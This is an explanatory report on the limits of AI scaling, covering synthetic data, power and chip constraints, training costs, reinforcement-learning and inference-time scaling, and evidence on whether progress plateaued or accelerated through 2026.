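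The experiment is often cited as proof that synthetic data must ruin models, but it depends on throwing away the human text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text in each round, the damage was much smaller. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing old data with adding to it. For a simple statistical model, they proved that the error after n rounds grows in proportion to n if each round replaces the data. If each round adds to the data, the error is at most proportional to

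1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which never exceeds 1.65. Each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so its errors matter less and less. Experiments with small language models gave the same pattern.

However, an error that stops growing may not keep falling. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob and colleagues proved for another simplified model that even a small constant share of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from reducing error. For a developer trying to keep scaling, that would be a plateau even though the model never got worse.

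Both proofs assume that nobody checks the synthetic text. Tests can catch errors in generated code, and proof checkers can reject false proofs, which gives the next model information that the previous one didn't have. Epoch AI thinks this could extend to other fields, because judging a research paper or a story is usually easier than writing one. But if the judge makes mistakes, the quality of the selected text may level off no matter how much the generator writes.

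Rewriting human text also helps, even without a check. In Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* report (2025), accuracy on short factual questions was 23.8% after ten passes over the same factual text and 28.9% after one pass over ten rewritten versions. Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rewritten text alone was no faster than web text. Textbook-style text written from scratch did worse, and mixtures containing it showed some of the pattern that theories of model collapse predict.

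So synthetic text has extended the supply of human text, but this evidence doesn't show that it could replace human text. Generating it also takes compute. If an existing model has N parameters and trained on D tokens, a successor with ten times the training compute should have 3.16 times the parameters and 3.16 times the tokens. The existing model would normally use 2 × N FLOP to write each token. Epoch AI assumes that the text will be good enough if the model reasons through each passage, which takes ten times as much compute. Writing all the successor's training text then takes 20 × N × 3.16 × D ≈ 63 × N × D FLOP, and training takes 6 × 3.16 × N × 3.16 × D ≈ 60 × N × D FLOP. Synthetic data would therefore roughly double the total compute. Epoch AI calls this estimate very speculative, but if it is right, developers could make up for a shortage of text with a moderate increase in compute.

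### Power and chips

In 2024, Epoch AI studied how large a training run could be by 2030. It considered four constraints, and estimated the power available both to a single site and to a network of sites across the United States. An "H100 equivalent" is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Constraint | Supply for one developer by 2030 | Largest possible run, in FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
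| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, including images and video | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delay | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Considering these limits together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10²⁵, would probably be possible by 2030. It judged power the most likely constraint, followed by chips.

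The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, whose 16,000 chips needed about 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that efficiency, and the run to last three times as long. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 200 times as much power, or nearly 6 gigawatts.

The assumption that training runs will become three times longer is doubtful. Epoch AI has since calculated that longer runs contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Without the threefold increase, the 2030 run would need about 17 gigawatts. Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI later forecast that the largest runs in 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts, according to a summary by the Longterm Wiki.

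Construction has been fast so far. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the largest AI data centres were approaching one gigawatt. According to its *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, growing about 3.3-fold a year. But larger sites take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives build times of one to three years for a very large data centre and four to five years for Meta's planned Hyperion site.

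The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the compute used in training runs has grown. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. Training runs can outgrow the chip supply only if developers run them for longer or devote a larger share of the world's chips to them. Developers have some room to increase that share, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, but they can't increase it indefinitely.

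The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take another 400-fold increase. If compute grows 5 times a year, that would happen in 2029, but at 2.5 times a year it would take until early 2032. Epoch AI still thought in *AI in 2030* that the trends could continue to the end of the decade. It listed investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely causes of a slowdown.

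### When extra chips stop saving time

Even unlimited chips and power wouldn't allow a run of any size within a fixed time. This delay limit, which Epoch AI calls the latency wall, follows from the order in which training happens:

1. A model reads its training text in batches and adjusts its parameters after each one. Every batch needs the parameters that the previous batch produced, so the batches have to run one after another.
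2. Within a batch, the signal passes through the layers in order, forwards to make predictions and then backwards to work out the adjustments.
3. Each layer takes some minimum time, because chips have to start each calculation and exchange results. Adding chips divides up the arithmetic but doesn't remove these delays.
4. A run therefore lasts at least the number of batches × the number of layers × the minimum time per layer.
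5. Larger batches mean fewer of them, but beyond a critical size the extra tokens barely improve each adjustment.

When the chips are in the same server, starting a calculation takes about 4.5 microseconds and exchanging the results takes 9.2. Each layer needs eight such rounds, four in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, which take about 110 microseconds. Epoch AI rounded this up to 120 and assumed batches of 60 million tokens, a rumoured figure for GPT-4. The largest model that could be trained in nine months would then have about 700 trillion parameters and be trained on 14,000 trillion tokens. Training would take 233 million batches, leaving a tenth of a second for each, just enough time for about 850 layers. The run would take about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

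Allowing more time for training helps less than one might expect. A run at the limit with ten times the compute takes 4.6 times as long, however many chips it uses, if depth grows with the cube root of the parameter count, training text grows in proportion to parameters and the batch size stays fixed.

A cluster of that size would also have to send results between servers, which would raise the minimum time per layer to about 400 microseconds and lower the limit to around 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. But the critical batch size probably grows with the model, which would raise the limit again, so the table gives a wide range. Engineers could also connect chips more directly or use fewer layers, although Chen and colleagues' results suggest that reducing usable depth would make training less efficient.

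Even the bottom of the range is 6,000 times Grok 4's compute. Developers will reach limits on power, chips or money long before this one, but they can't get past it by spending more unless the hardware or the training method changes.

### What it costs

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, while compute grows by a factor of 5. Each dollar therefore buys about 1.4 times as much compute as the year before. If spending stopped growing, compute would grow only at this slower rate, and a tenfold increase would take more than six years instead of about a year and a half. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that limits on both compute and natural text will slow growth, which would be an input plateau like the one in airliner speeds.

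Spending is still growing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that this spending is growing fourfold each year. Three more years at that rate would raise Anthropic's annual spending from about $40 billion to $2.6 trillion.

Anthropic has already committed to spending much more. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. Revenue has been growing even faster than spending, so Anthropic may be able to afford these commitments, but only if that continues.

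Epoch AI argues that spending trillions of dollars on chips would make sense if AI could do a large part of the work for which the world pays workers about $60 trillion a year. The cluster for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost hundreds of billions, so whether anyone builds it depends partly on how capable earlier models are. A plateau in capability could cause spending to plateau, making it hard to find out whether a larger run would have worked.

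### The 10²⁶ FLOP disclosure

Kaplan also wrote in the article of December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less (IT之家, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*). The figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

This is surprisingly low, because it means that most of these models used less than five times GPT-4's estimated compute, three years or more after GPT-4 came out. If the largest runs had grown fivefold a year from GPT-4, they would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by March 2026. Epoch AI had estimated that Grok-3 passed 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025 and projected around 30 models above that level by the start of 2027.

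"Most" allows for exceptions, and Nesov notes in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. He had earlier guessed about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos 5, but since the disclosure he assumes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5.

A shortage of text or money cannot explain why the typical run was so small. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP requires about 18 trillion tokens. Even at 120 tokens per parameter, it requires only 45 trillion, well below the 75 trillion left after strict filtering of the web. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that rate and $2 an hour, 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $140 million. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, enough for about 40 such runs.

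Much of the rest presumably went into experiments. Epoch AI found that final training runs used less than half of research and development compute at all three companies it examined, including the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai. Chips were also scarce in 2024 and 2025, and a larger model costs more to serve to every customer. Anthropic seems to have had better uses for its chips than making each model as large as possible.

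Sam McCandlish, who worked with Kaplan on the 2020 scaling laws and is also an Anthropic co-founder, says outsiders had overestimated the compute used to train Claude. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that he, like Kaplan, credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so its figures may not be typical.

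The disclosure shows that Anthropic mostly didn't try larger runs, so sceptics can't treat the modest size of recent models as evidence that such runs failed. It also means that believers in scaling can't credit the fall in Anthropic's loss during 2026 mainly to raw compute. Epoch AI considers a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP feasible, but the largest run on its list used only 5 × 10²⁶. Better algorithms should make any run between 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP achieve more than the old curves predict, provided that their advantage doesn't shrink with scale.

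Anthropic has put off its next large pretraining run until January 2027 as a voluntary step towards slowing down. Nesov guesses the run will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, at least 15 times as much as most of the company's 2026 models.

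## Scaling reinforcement learning and reasoning time

Developers can also use compute outside pretraining, for reinforcement learning or to let the finished model work longer on each question. Neither requires trillions of new tokens, so both could keep improving models after training text runs short, unless they have limits of their own.

### Learning from right and wrong answers

GRPO, a widely used method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trains models on tasks that a program can check. It works roughly like this:

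1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, say 16.
2. A program gives each attempt a score of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The method subtracts the average score. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt ends up with +0.75 and each wrong one with −0.25.
4. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

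If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, step 3 leaves only zeros and the model learns nothing from that problem. A problem is therefore useful only while the model succeeds on some attempts and fails on others.

Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail score gives a model far less information per token than pretraining does. In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining. That is plausible for prose, since the loss that Zhong and colleagues measured on Reddit stories equals 3.7 bits per token. A pass-or-fail score provides at most 1 bit, however long the attempt. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, Ord's rough figure for early reasoning models, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, or about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. Tasks at the edge of o3's ability may have taken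 a million tokens, which would make the ratio about 3 million.

An attempt provides at most 1 bit of information, and only when the model is equally likely to succeed or fail. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, an attempt provides only 0.08 bits on average, because the result is nearly always the expected failure. The attempts also use a lot of chip time. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains that a model generates long text much less efficiently than it processes existing text, because moving data in and out of memory slows the chips down.

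But some bits are more useful than others, and Ord grants that knowing whether a solution works is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Kaplan's comparisons of models with equal loss also suggest that reinforcement learning can produce large gains from very little information. The shortage of information therefore makes reinforcement learning compute-intensive but doesn't limit what it can achieve.

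Ord suspects that the main drawback of reinforcement learning is that its gains are narrow. It improves the skills that developers pick, whereas pretraining taught models about thousands of subjects that nobody had specifically chosen. DeepMind's Atari agents became superhuman at single games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. In a 2026 comment, Ord warned that benchmark scores have become a poorer guide to a model's other abilities.

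### An S-shaped curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) on measuring how reinforcement learning scales. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 50,000 maths problems and tested it on 1,000 others. They fitted the success rate R after C GPU-hours with

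R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B).

R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The table shows two invented recipes that both start at 25% and have B = 1.

| GPU-hours | Ceiling 65%, halfway at 4,000 | Ceiling 55%, halfway at 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 38% | 40% |
| 4,000 | 45% | 45% |
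| 16,000 | 57% | 52% |
| 64,000 | 63% | 54% |

A developer who compared the recipes at 2,000 GPU-hours would choose the wrong one. Khatri and colleagues found real cases like this, and warn in their slides that longer training can't fix a recipe with a low ceiling.

One of the largest improvements came from using 32-bit numbers in the network's last layer, which raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. The software that generates the attempts and the software that trains on them can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and the 32-bit numbers reduced this mismatch. Better loss functions, larger batches, longer chains of thought and a larger model also raised the ceiling. Changing how the method averages and rescales the scores mostly made training faster, as did sending updated parameters to the generating chips without waiting for a batch to finish.

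The division between raising the ceiling and speeding up training is not clean. When Khatri and colleagues undid one choice at a time in their finished recipe, most versions reached nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Dropping problems that the model had already mastered raised the ceiling in one experiment, but in their summary they list the choice of problems as affecting speed.

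The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. An S-curve fitted to the first half gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and the second half followed the prediction closely. A power law fitted to the same half gave a ceiling of 100%, or 74% with more of the early training left out. The S-curve clearly forecast better, but its forecast covered only a doubling of compute, whereas Chinchilla used nearly 200 times as much compute as the largest fixed-budget run used to design it.

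The 64.5% ceiling is also specific to one model trained on one set of problems. A larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama 4 Scout, overtook the small model using a sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute and was heading for a much higher ceiling. Khatri and colleagues leave to future work the question of how the ceiling depends on model size, pretraining compute and the supply of problems. Until that is known, a levelling reinforcement-learning curve is a reason to change the recipe or the base model, but it is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

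### Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales poorly

OpenAI launched o1 with two charts of its scores on AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. One showed the effect of more reinforcement learning and the other the effect of more reasoning time. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compared their slopes and drew a pessimistic conclusion in five steps:

1. With 100 times the reasoning-time compute, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times the reinforcement-learning compute, it rose only from about 33% to 66%.
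2. At half the slope, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chart for o3 fits this, with a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.
3. Earlier work suggests that 100 times the pretraining compute, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, is worth about 1,000 times the reasoning-time compute.
4. A jump of that size would therefore take about a million times as much reinforcement learning.
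5. Developers could afford the early increases because they started from almost nothing. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total training bill by 5.5.

A chart from xAI suggests that Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025. For another millionfold increase, xAI would have to replace each chip in its data centre with five new data centres and use five years of the world's electricity. Ord therefore expected one or two more cheap jumps in reasoning after GPT-5. After that, most gains from compute would have to come from longer reasoning, which customers pay for each time they use the model.

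The fifth step is simple arithmetic and hard to dispute. The millionfold figure is much less certain because it combines two rough conversions, and a small error in either exponent changes it greatly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the slopes come from a few points on one company's charts, and notes that the recipe of Khatri and colleagues had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though at a much smaller scale. If the slope also doubled for frontier models, the 10,000 in step 2 would become 100, and the million in step 4 would become 1,000.

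Ord linked the shallow slope to the shortage of information, but a commenter on *How well does RL scale?*, a version of the essay, pointed out that a constant disadvantage wouldn't explain it. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining, its curve would shift sideways on a logarithmic axis but keep the same slope. The curve flattens only if the disadvantage grows during training.

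Attempts that grow longer during training would do that. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and its average attempt grew steadily from about 500 tokens to 9,000 over 8,000 training steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. Ord agreed that this could explain part of the poor slope. The commenter guessed that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, rather than a million times as much. Developers could also limit the length of the attempts.

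Another commenter argued that Ord's comparison misses the main benefit of reinforcement learning, which is to raise the level at which a model's score stops improving with more reasoning time. On this view, GPT-4 would not catch up with GPT-5 even with unlimited time. Ord replied that reinforcement learning makes longer reasoning useful, but that someone still has to pay for that reasoning. If each query cost 1,000 times as much, a subscriber who now pays less than a dollar a day would have to pay hundreds of dollars a day.

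Such costs tend to fall over time. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million tokens to reach that score, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that pace, a thousandfold increase in cost would disappear in three to four and a half years. Epoch AI adds that the trend may slow, and that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small, cheap models.

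Ord's premise that pretraining had stalled has held up least well, because OpenAI's pretraining loss fell steeply in 2026. Anthropic's models also kept improving that year, although most of them took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including reinforcement learning. Neither fact is enough to determine how much models now gain from more reinforcement learning, because pretraining and algorithms improved at the same time.

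### New abilities or old ones

In reinforcement learning, a model gets no useful signal from a problem it never solves, so the training may only be able to make a model do more often what it could already do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, in which a model gets k attempts at each problem and passes if at least one is right.

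Reinforcement learning can make a model far more useful while reducing the range of problems it can solve at all. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance per attempt of solving each of 100 problems, and after training it has a 60% chance on 50 of them and no chance on the rest. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2% to 30%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves about 99 problems and the trained model only 50.

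Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. As they trained a 7-billion-parameter model, its first-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share it could solve in 256 attempts fell.

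Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 hard problems it had solved, and on 24 of them at least one chain of thought was sound. Guessing is even less plausible for code that must pass a series of tests. Yue and colleagues also tried distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one. Distillation raised the success rate at every number of attempts, so the method can detect a wider range of abilities.

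Their experiments used fairly small models and modest amounts of reinforcement learning, and they left open whether more would change the result. A project called ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. According to Khatri and colleagues, it found solution strategies beyond those of the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, in which problems are deliberately chosen and ordered, can also take a model beyond its base. This could work because practice on easier problems may help the model solve harder ones, which it can then learn from.

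For long tasks, the distinction between new and old abilities matters much less in practice. If a task requires 20 decisions and the base model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 95% per decision, the model completes the task 36% of the time. The base model could in principle produce the same solution, but it would have only a 0.02% chance of doing so in 256 attempts. Epoch AI likewise says that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do many of METR's tasks that they previously couldn't do with any amount of reasoning time.

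If Yue and colleagues are right in general, the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. Reinforcement learning would stop helping once the model could solve on its first attempt everything its base model could solve in many, and a plateau in pretraining would eventually become a plateau in capability. Their models were still far from that point, with first-attempt success after training more than 40 percentage points below the base model's success in 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning can create new abilities, its limit depends on compute and the supply of checkable tasks, and capability could keep rising after pretraining stopped improving.

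The evidence that the base model sets a ceiling is good for short problems and moderate training. It is weak for long tasks, where making each step more reliable can make a practically impossible task routine. The base model probably still matters for long tasks, since OpenAI's major mathematical results followed a switch to a base model with a lower loss.

### A hundred attempts at one problem

Repeated sampling, the simplest way to use more reasoning-time compute, means asking the same model the same question many times. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 500 attempts, it is over 99%.

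Generating 100 answers helps only if someone can recognise the correct one. Picking one at random brings the chance of being right back to 1%. Taking the most common answer works when the model gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one, which is unlikely when it is right only 1% of the time.

An imperfect checker also limits how much extra attempts can help. Suppose a model answers correctly 1% of the time, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. In 10,000 attempts, the checker will accept about 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is correct only about half the time. A million attempts would give the same proportion. Beyond some point, improving the checker raises accuracy more than any number of extra attempts.

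Averages can also mislead, because some problems are harder for the model than others. If the model has a 2% chance on half the problems and none on the rest, its average is still 1%. But with 100 attempts per problem, it solves 43% of the set, instead of the 63% it would solve if it had a 1% chance on every problem, and it can't solve more than half with any number of attempts.

A longer chain of thought can sometimes get past this limit because each step can build on the last, whereas repeated sampling only gives the model more chances at what it can already do. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, with enough intermediate steps, a transformer can solve problems that it cannot solve in a single pass.

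### Where returns have flattened

Performance curves flatten in several published tests from 2025 and 2026. Ord found that using 100 times the reasoning-time compute often raises a model's benchmark score from 20% to 80%, but that some combinations of model, method and benchmark level off below 80%. A commenter on *How well does RL scale?* noticed that expensive models such as Grok 4 and GPT-5 Pro gained little for their extra cost on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. The commenter added that the cheaper Grok 4 Fast had since done much better for its price, so the flattening may have been specific to those models.

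Time horizons have shown both very steep and very shallow returns to compute. In a February 2026 reply to *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ord estimated from charts that, at small budgets, some models' horizons grow as the fifth power of compute or faster. Doubling the compute would then multiply task length by at least 32. At large budgets the returns become poor. The title's distinction matters because a task twice as long may simply need twice as many steps, so returns diminish only if compute grows faster than task length.

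In reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model levelled off near 65%. With small batches, the model's scores on outside benchmarks stopped rising early. Their main measure would have missed this, because the model kept improving on held-out problems from the same collection as its training problems. Larger batches avoided the early flattening.

Nobody seems to have published a good test of the longest chains of thought. GPT-5.6 Sol has a context window of a million tokens, and to reason beyond that it has to replace earlier reasoning with a summary, which may lose something important. The usual scaling curves stop before that length. Ord guesses that they would continue past it with a slightly lower slope.

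## Telling a plateau from a pause

Curves for single models and training recipes can flatten while the field as a whole keeps improving. In late 2024, progress across the field seemed to be slowing too. The two years since show how hard it is to tell during a slowdown whether it will last.

### Disappointing training runs

Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* recounts press reports from the time. Bloomberg reported that a coming version of Google's Gemini was falling short of the company's expectations, and that Anthropic's timetable for Claude 3.5 Opus had slipped. The Information reported that OpenAI's Orion, the intended successor to GPT-4, improved on earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The companies' releases were consistent with these reports. Anthropic had promised 3.5 Opus for 2024 and then removed the promise from its website,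 and Google hadn't released a new large model for a year.

The research firm SemiAnalysis gave a different account of Claude 3.5 Opus. It said Anthropic had finished the model, which had scaled as it should, and was using it internally to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to score Sonnet's answers. That made commercial sense, since Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for the previous Opus and $15 for Sonnet.

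Understanding AI wrote that both accounts could be true. A company with a dramatically better large model would have sold it at a high price, and OpenAI had just introduced a $200-a-month subscription. It is reasonable to infer that the models were not dramatically better, but this doesn't show that scaling had failed. A model can reach exactly the loss its developers predicted and still not be worth five times the price of a smaller one. To settle the matter, the companies would have had to publish the predicted and actual losses for these runs.

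### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer he believed OpenAI had judged it worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models, which was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective. Earlier GPT models had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and continuing that pattern with GPT-5, released in August, would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, which seemed to confirm that scaling was over.

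Both models look better on the Epoch Capabilities Index, although it didn't exist when they came out. The table gives Epoch AI's scores.

| Model | Released | ECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
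| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

GPT-4.5 was the best non-reasoning model when it came out. Non-reasoning models improved by about 6 points a year, so the expected score two years after GPT-4 was about 138, almost exactly what GPT-4.5 got. The match is partly circular, because GPT-4.5 is one of the models used to calculate the trend. GPT-4.5 was disappointing only in comparison with the new reasoning models such as o1, which had come out ten weeks earlier and scored 5 points more.

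GPT-5 had a similar problem. It scored 24 points more than GPT-4 but only 3 more than o3, which was less than four months old. Users had already received most of the improvement in models with other names, so GPT-5 felt like a small step.

### Failed scaling, scarce chips or cheaper gains

People explained the slower growth of pretraining in three ways, and each explanation led to a different forecast.

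If scaling had failed, larger training runs would keep disappointing no matter how many chips companies bought. Grok 4 seemed to fit this pattern, since xAI had pretrained it on more data than any other model, yet it wasn't markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. But some observers blamed xAI's algorithms, and one model with an unusual training recipe isn't enough to tell whether the recipe was weak or scaling had failed.

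If a chip shortage caused the slowdown, the scaling of pretraining would resume once new data centres opened. The arithmetic supports this explanation. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An H100 is about three times as powerful, so a run of the same length with a hundred times the compute would need more than 800,000 of them. You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and it needed many of those to serve customers and run experiments. Even a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would probably have used half of them for three months. Increasing compute a hundredfold every two years also requires computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You considers unrealistic.

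The third explanation was that post-training had become the cheaper way to improve a model, and that pretraining would resume once the easy gains from reinforcement learning ran out. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, held this view and wrote that "pre-training isn't dead".

The last two explanations have held up better, since OpenAI's pretraining loss fell steeply in 2026. But the jump to 10²⁷ FLOP that seemed due in 2025 remains largely untested. You's forecast was that no new pretraining run of that size would happen before 2027, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a tenth of that compute. The evidence shows that pretraining can still improve models, but not what the very large runs would have achieved.

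### The trend before and after reasoning models

The top ECI score rose by only 1.4 points between March 2023 and April 2024, then another 15 by December 2024. The best scores were climbing unusually fast when reports appeared that scaling had hit a wall. The small rise in the earlier period is also uncertain, because the 90% confidence interval for GPT-4's score runs from 121 to 130.

Epoch AI later dated the acceleration to April 2024, when the top score began to grow 90% faster. METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. Nobody could have established either date at the time, because a change in slope shows only after several models have followed the new trend.

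Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for acceleration on four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record, ranging from a straight line to a curve that goes to infinity at a definite date. It then scored each curve mainly on how well it predicted the following six months, and repeated the process with progressively more of the record. This is a much fairer test than checking how closely each curve fits the data used to draw it.

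Progress on three of the four measures had sped up. Two straight lines fit each one best, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep as the line for other models. But several other accelerating curves predicted each measure nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. The fourth measure, built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect.

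The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. A plateau in work that is harder to check could have gone unnoticed, because few benchmarks have tracked such work for enough years.

In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl noted that the gains of 2025 came largely without larger training runs. The best score on FrontierMath, for example, rose from about 10% to 25% within the year. They inferred that further gains were more likely than a plateau. That is plausible for capability, but gains made without larger training runs are not evidence either way about whether scaling up pretraining would still help.

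### The jump with Claude Mythos Preview

After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the worry about a plateau gave way to the question of whether progress was accelerating. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the model represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the index. Outside estimates put it roughly on the existing trend on Epoch AI's version. Todd's best guess was that the results differed because Anthropic's version contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own.

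Todd considered four explanations:

- The jump was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after lagging on Epoch AI's index.
- Anthropic had increased training compute by an unusual amount, which it couldn't keep doing. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times as large.
- Models were acquiring general skills, such as planning and correcting errors, that would make ever longer tasks easy.
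- AI was making Anthropic's researchers so productive that progress had sped up.

Todd thought the first two most likely. The researchers estimated that Mythos quadrupled their output. Todd preferred an outside estimate of 1.6 times, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast because research also needs compute.

One model can't establish a trend. Anthropic's own estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.9 to 4.3 times, depending on which earlier model it took as the turning point. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was about one point above the earlier trend line, while Mythos Preview was almost six points above it. That difference is consistent with a one-off gain from size, but also with an acceleration that hadn't yet reached the Opus models.

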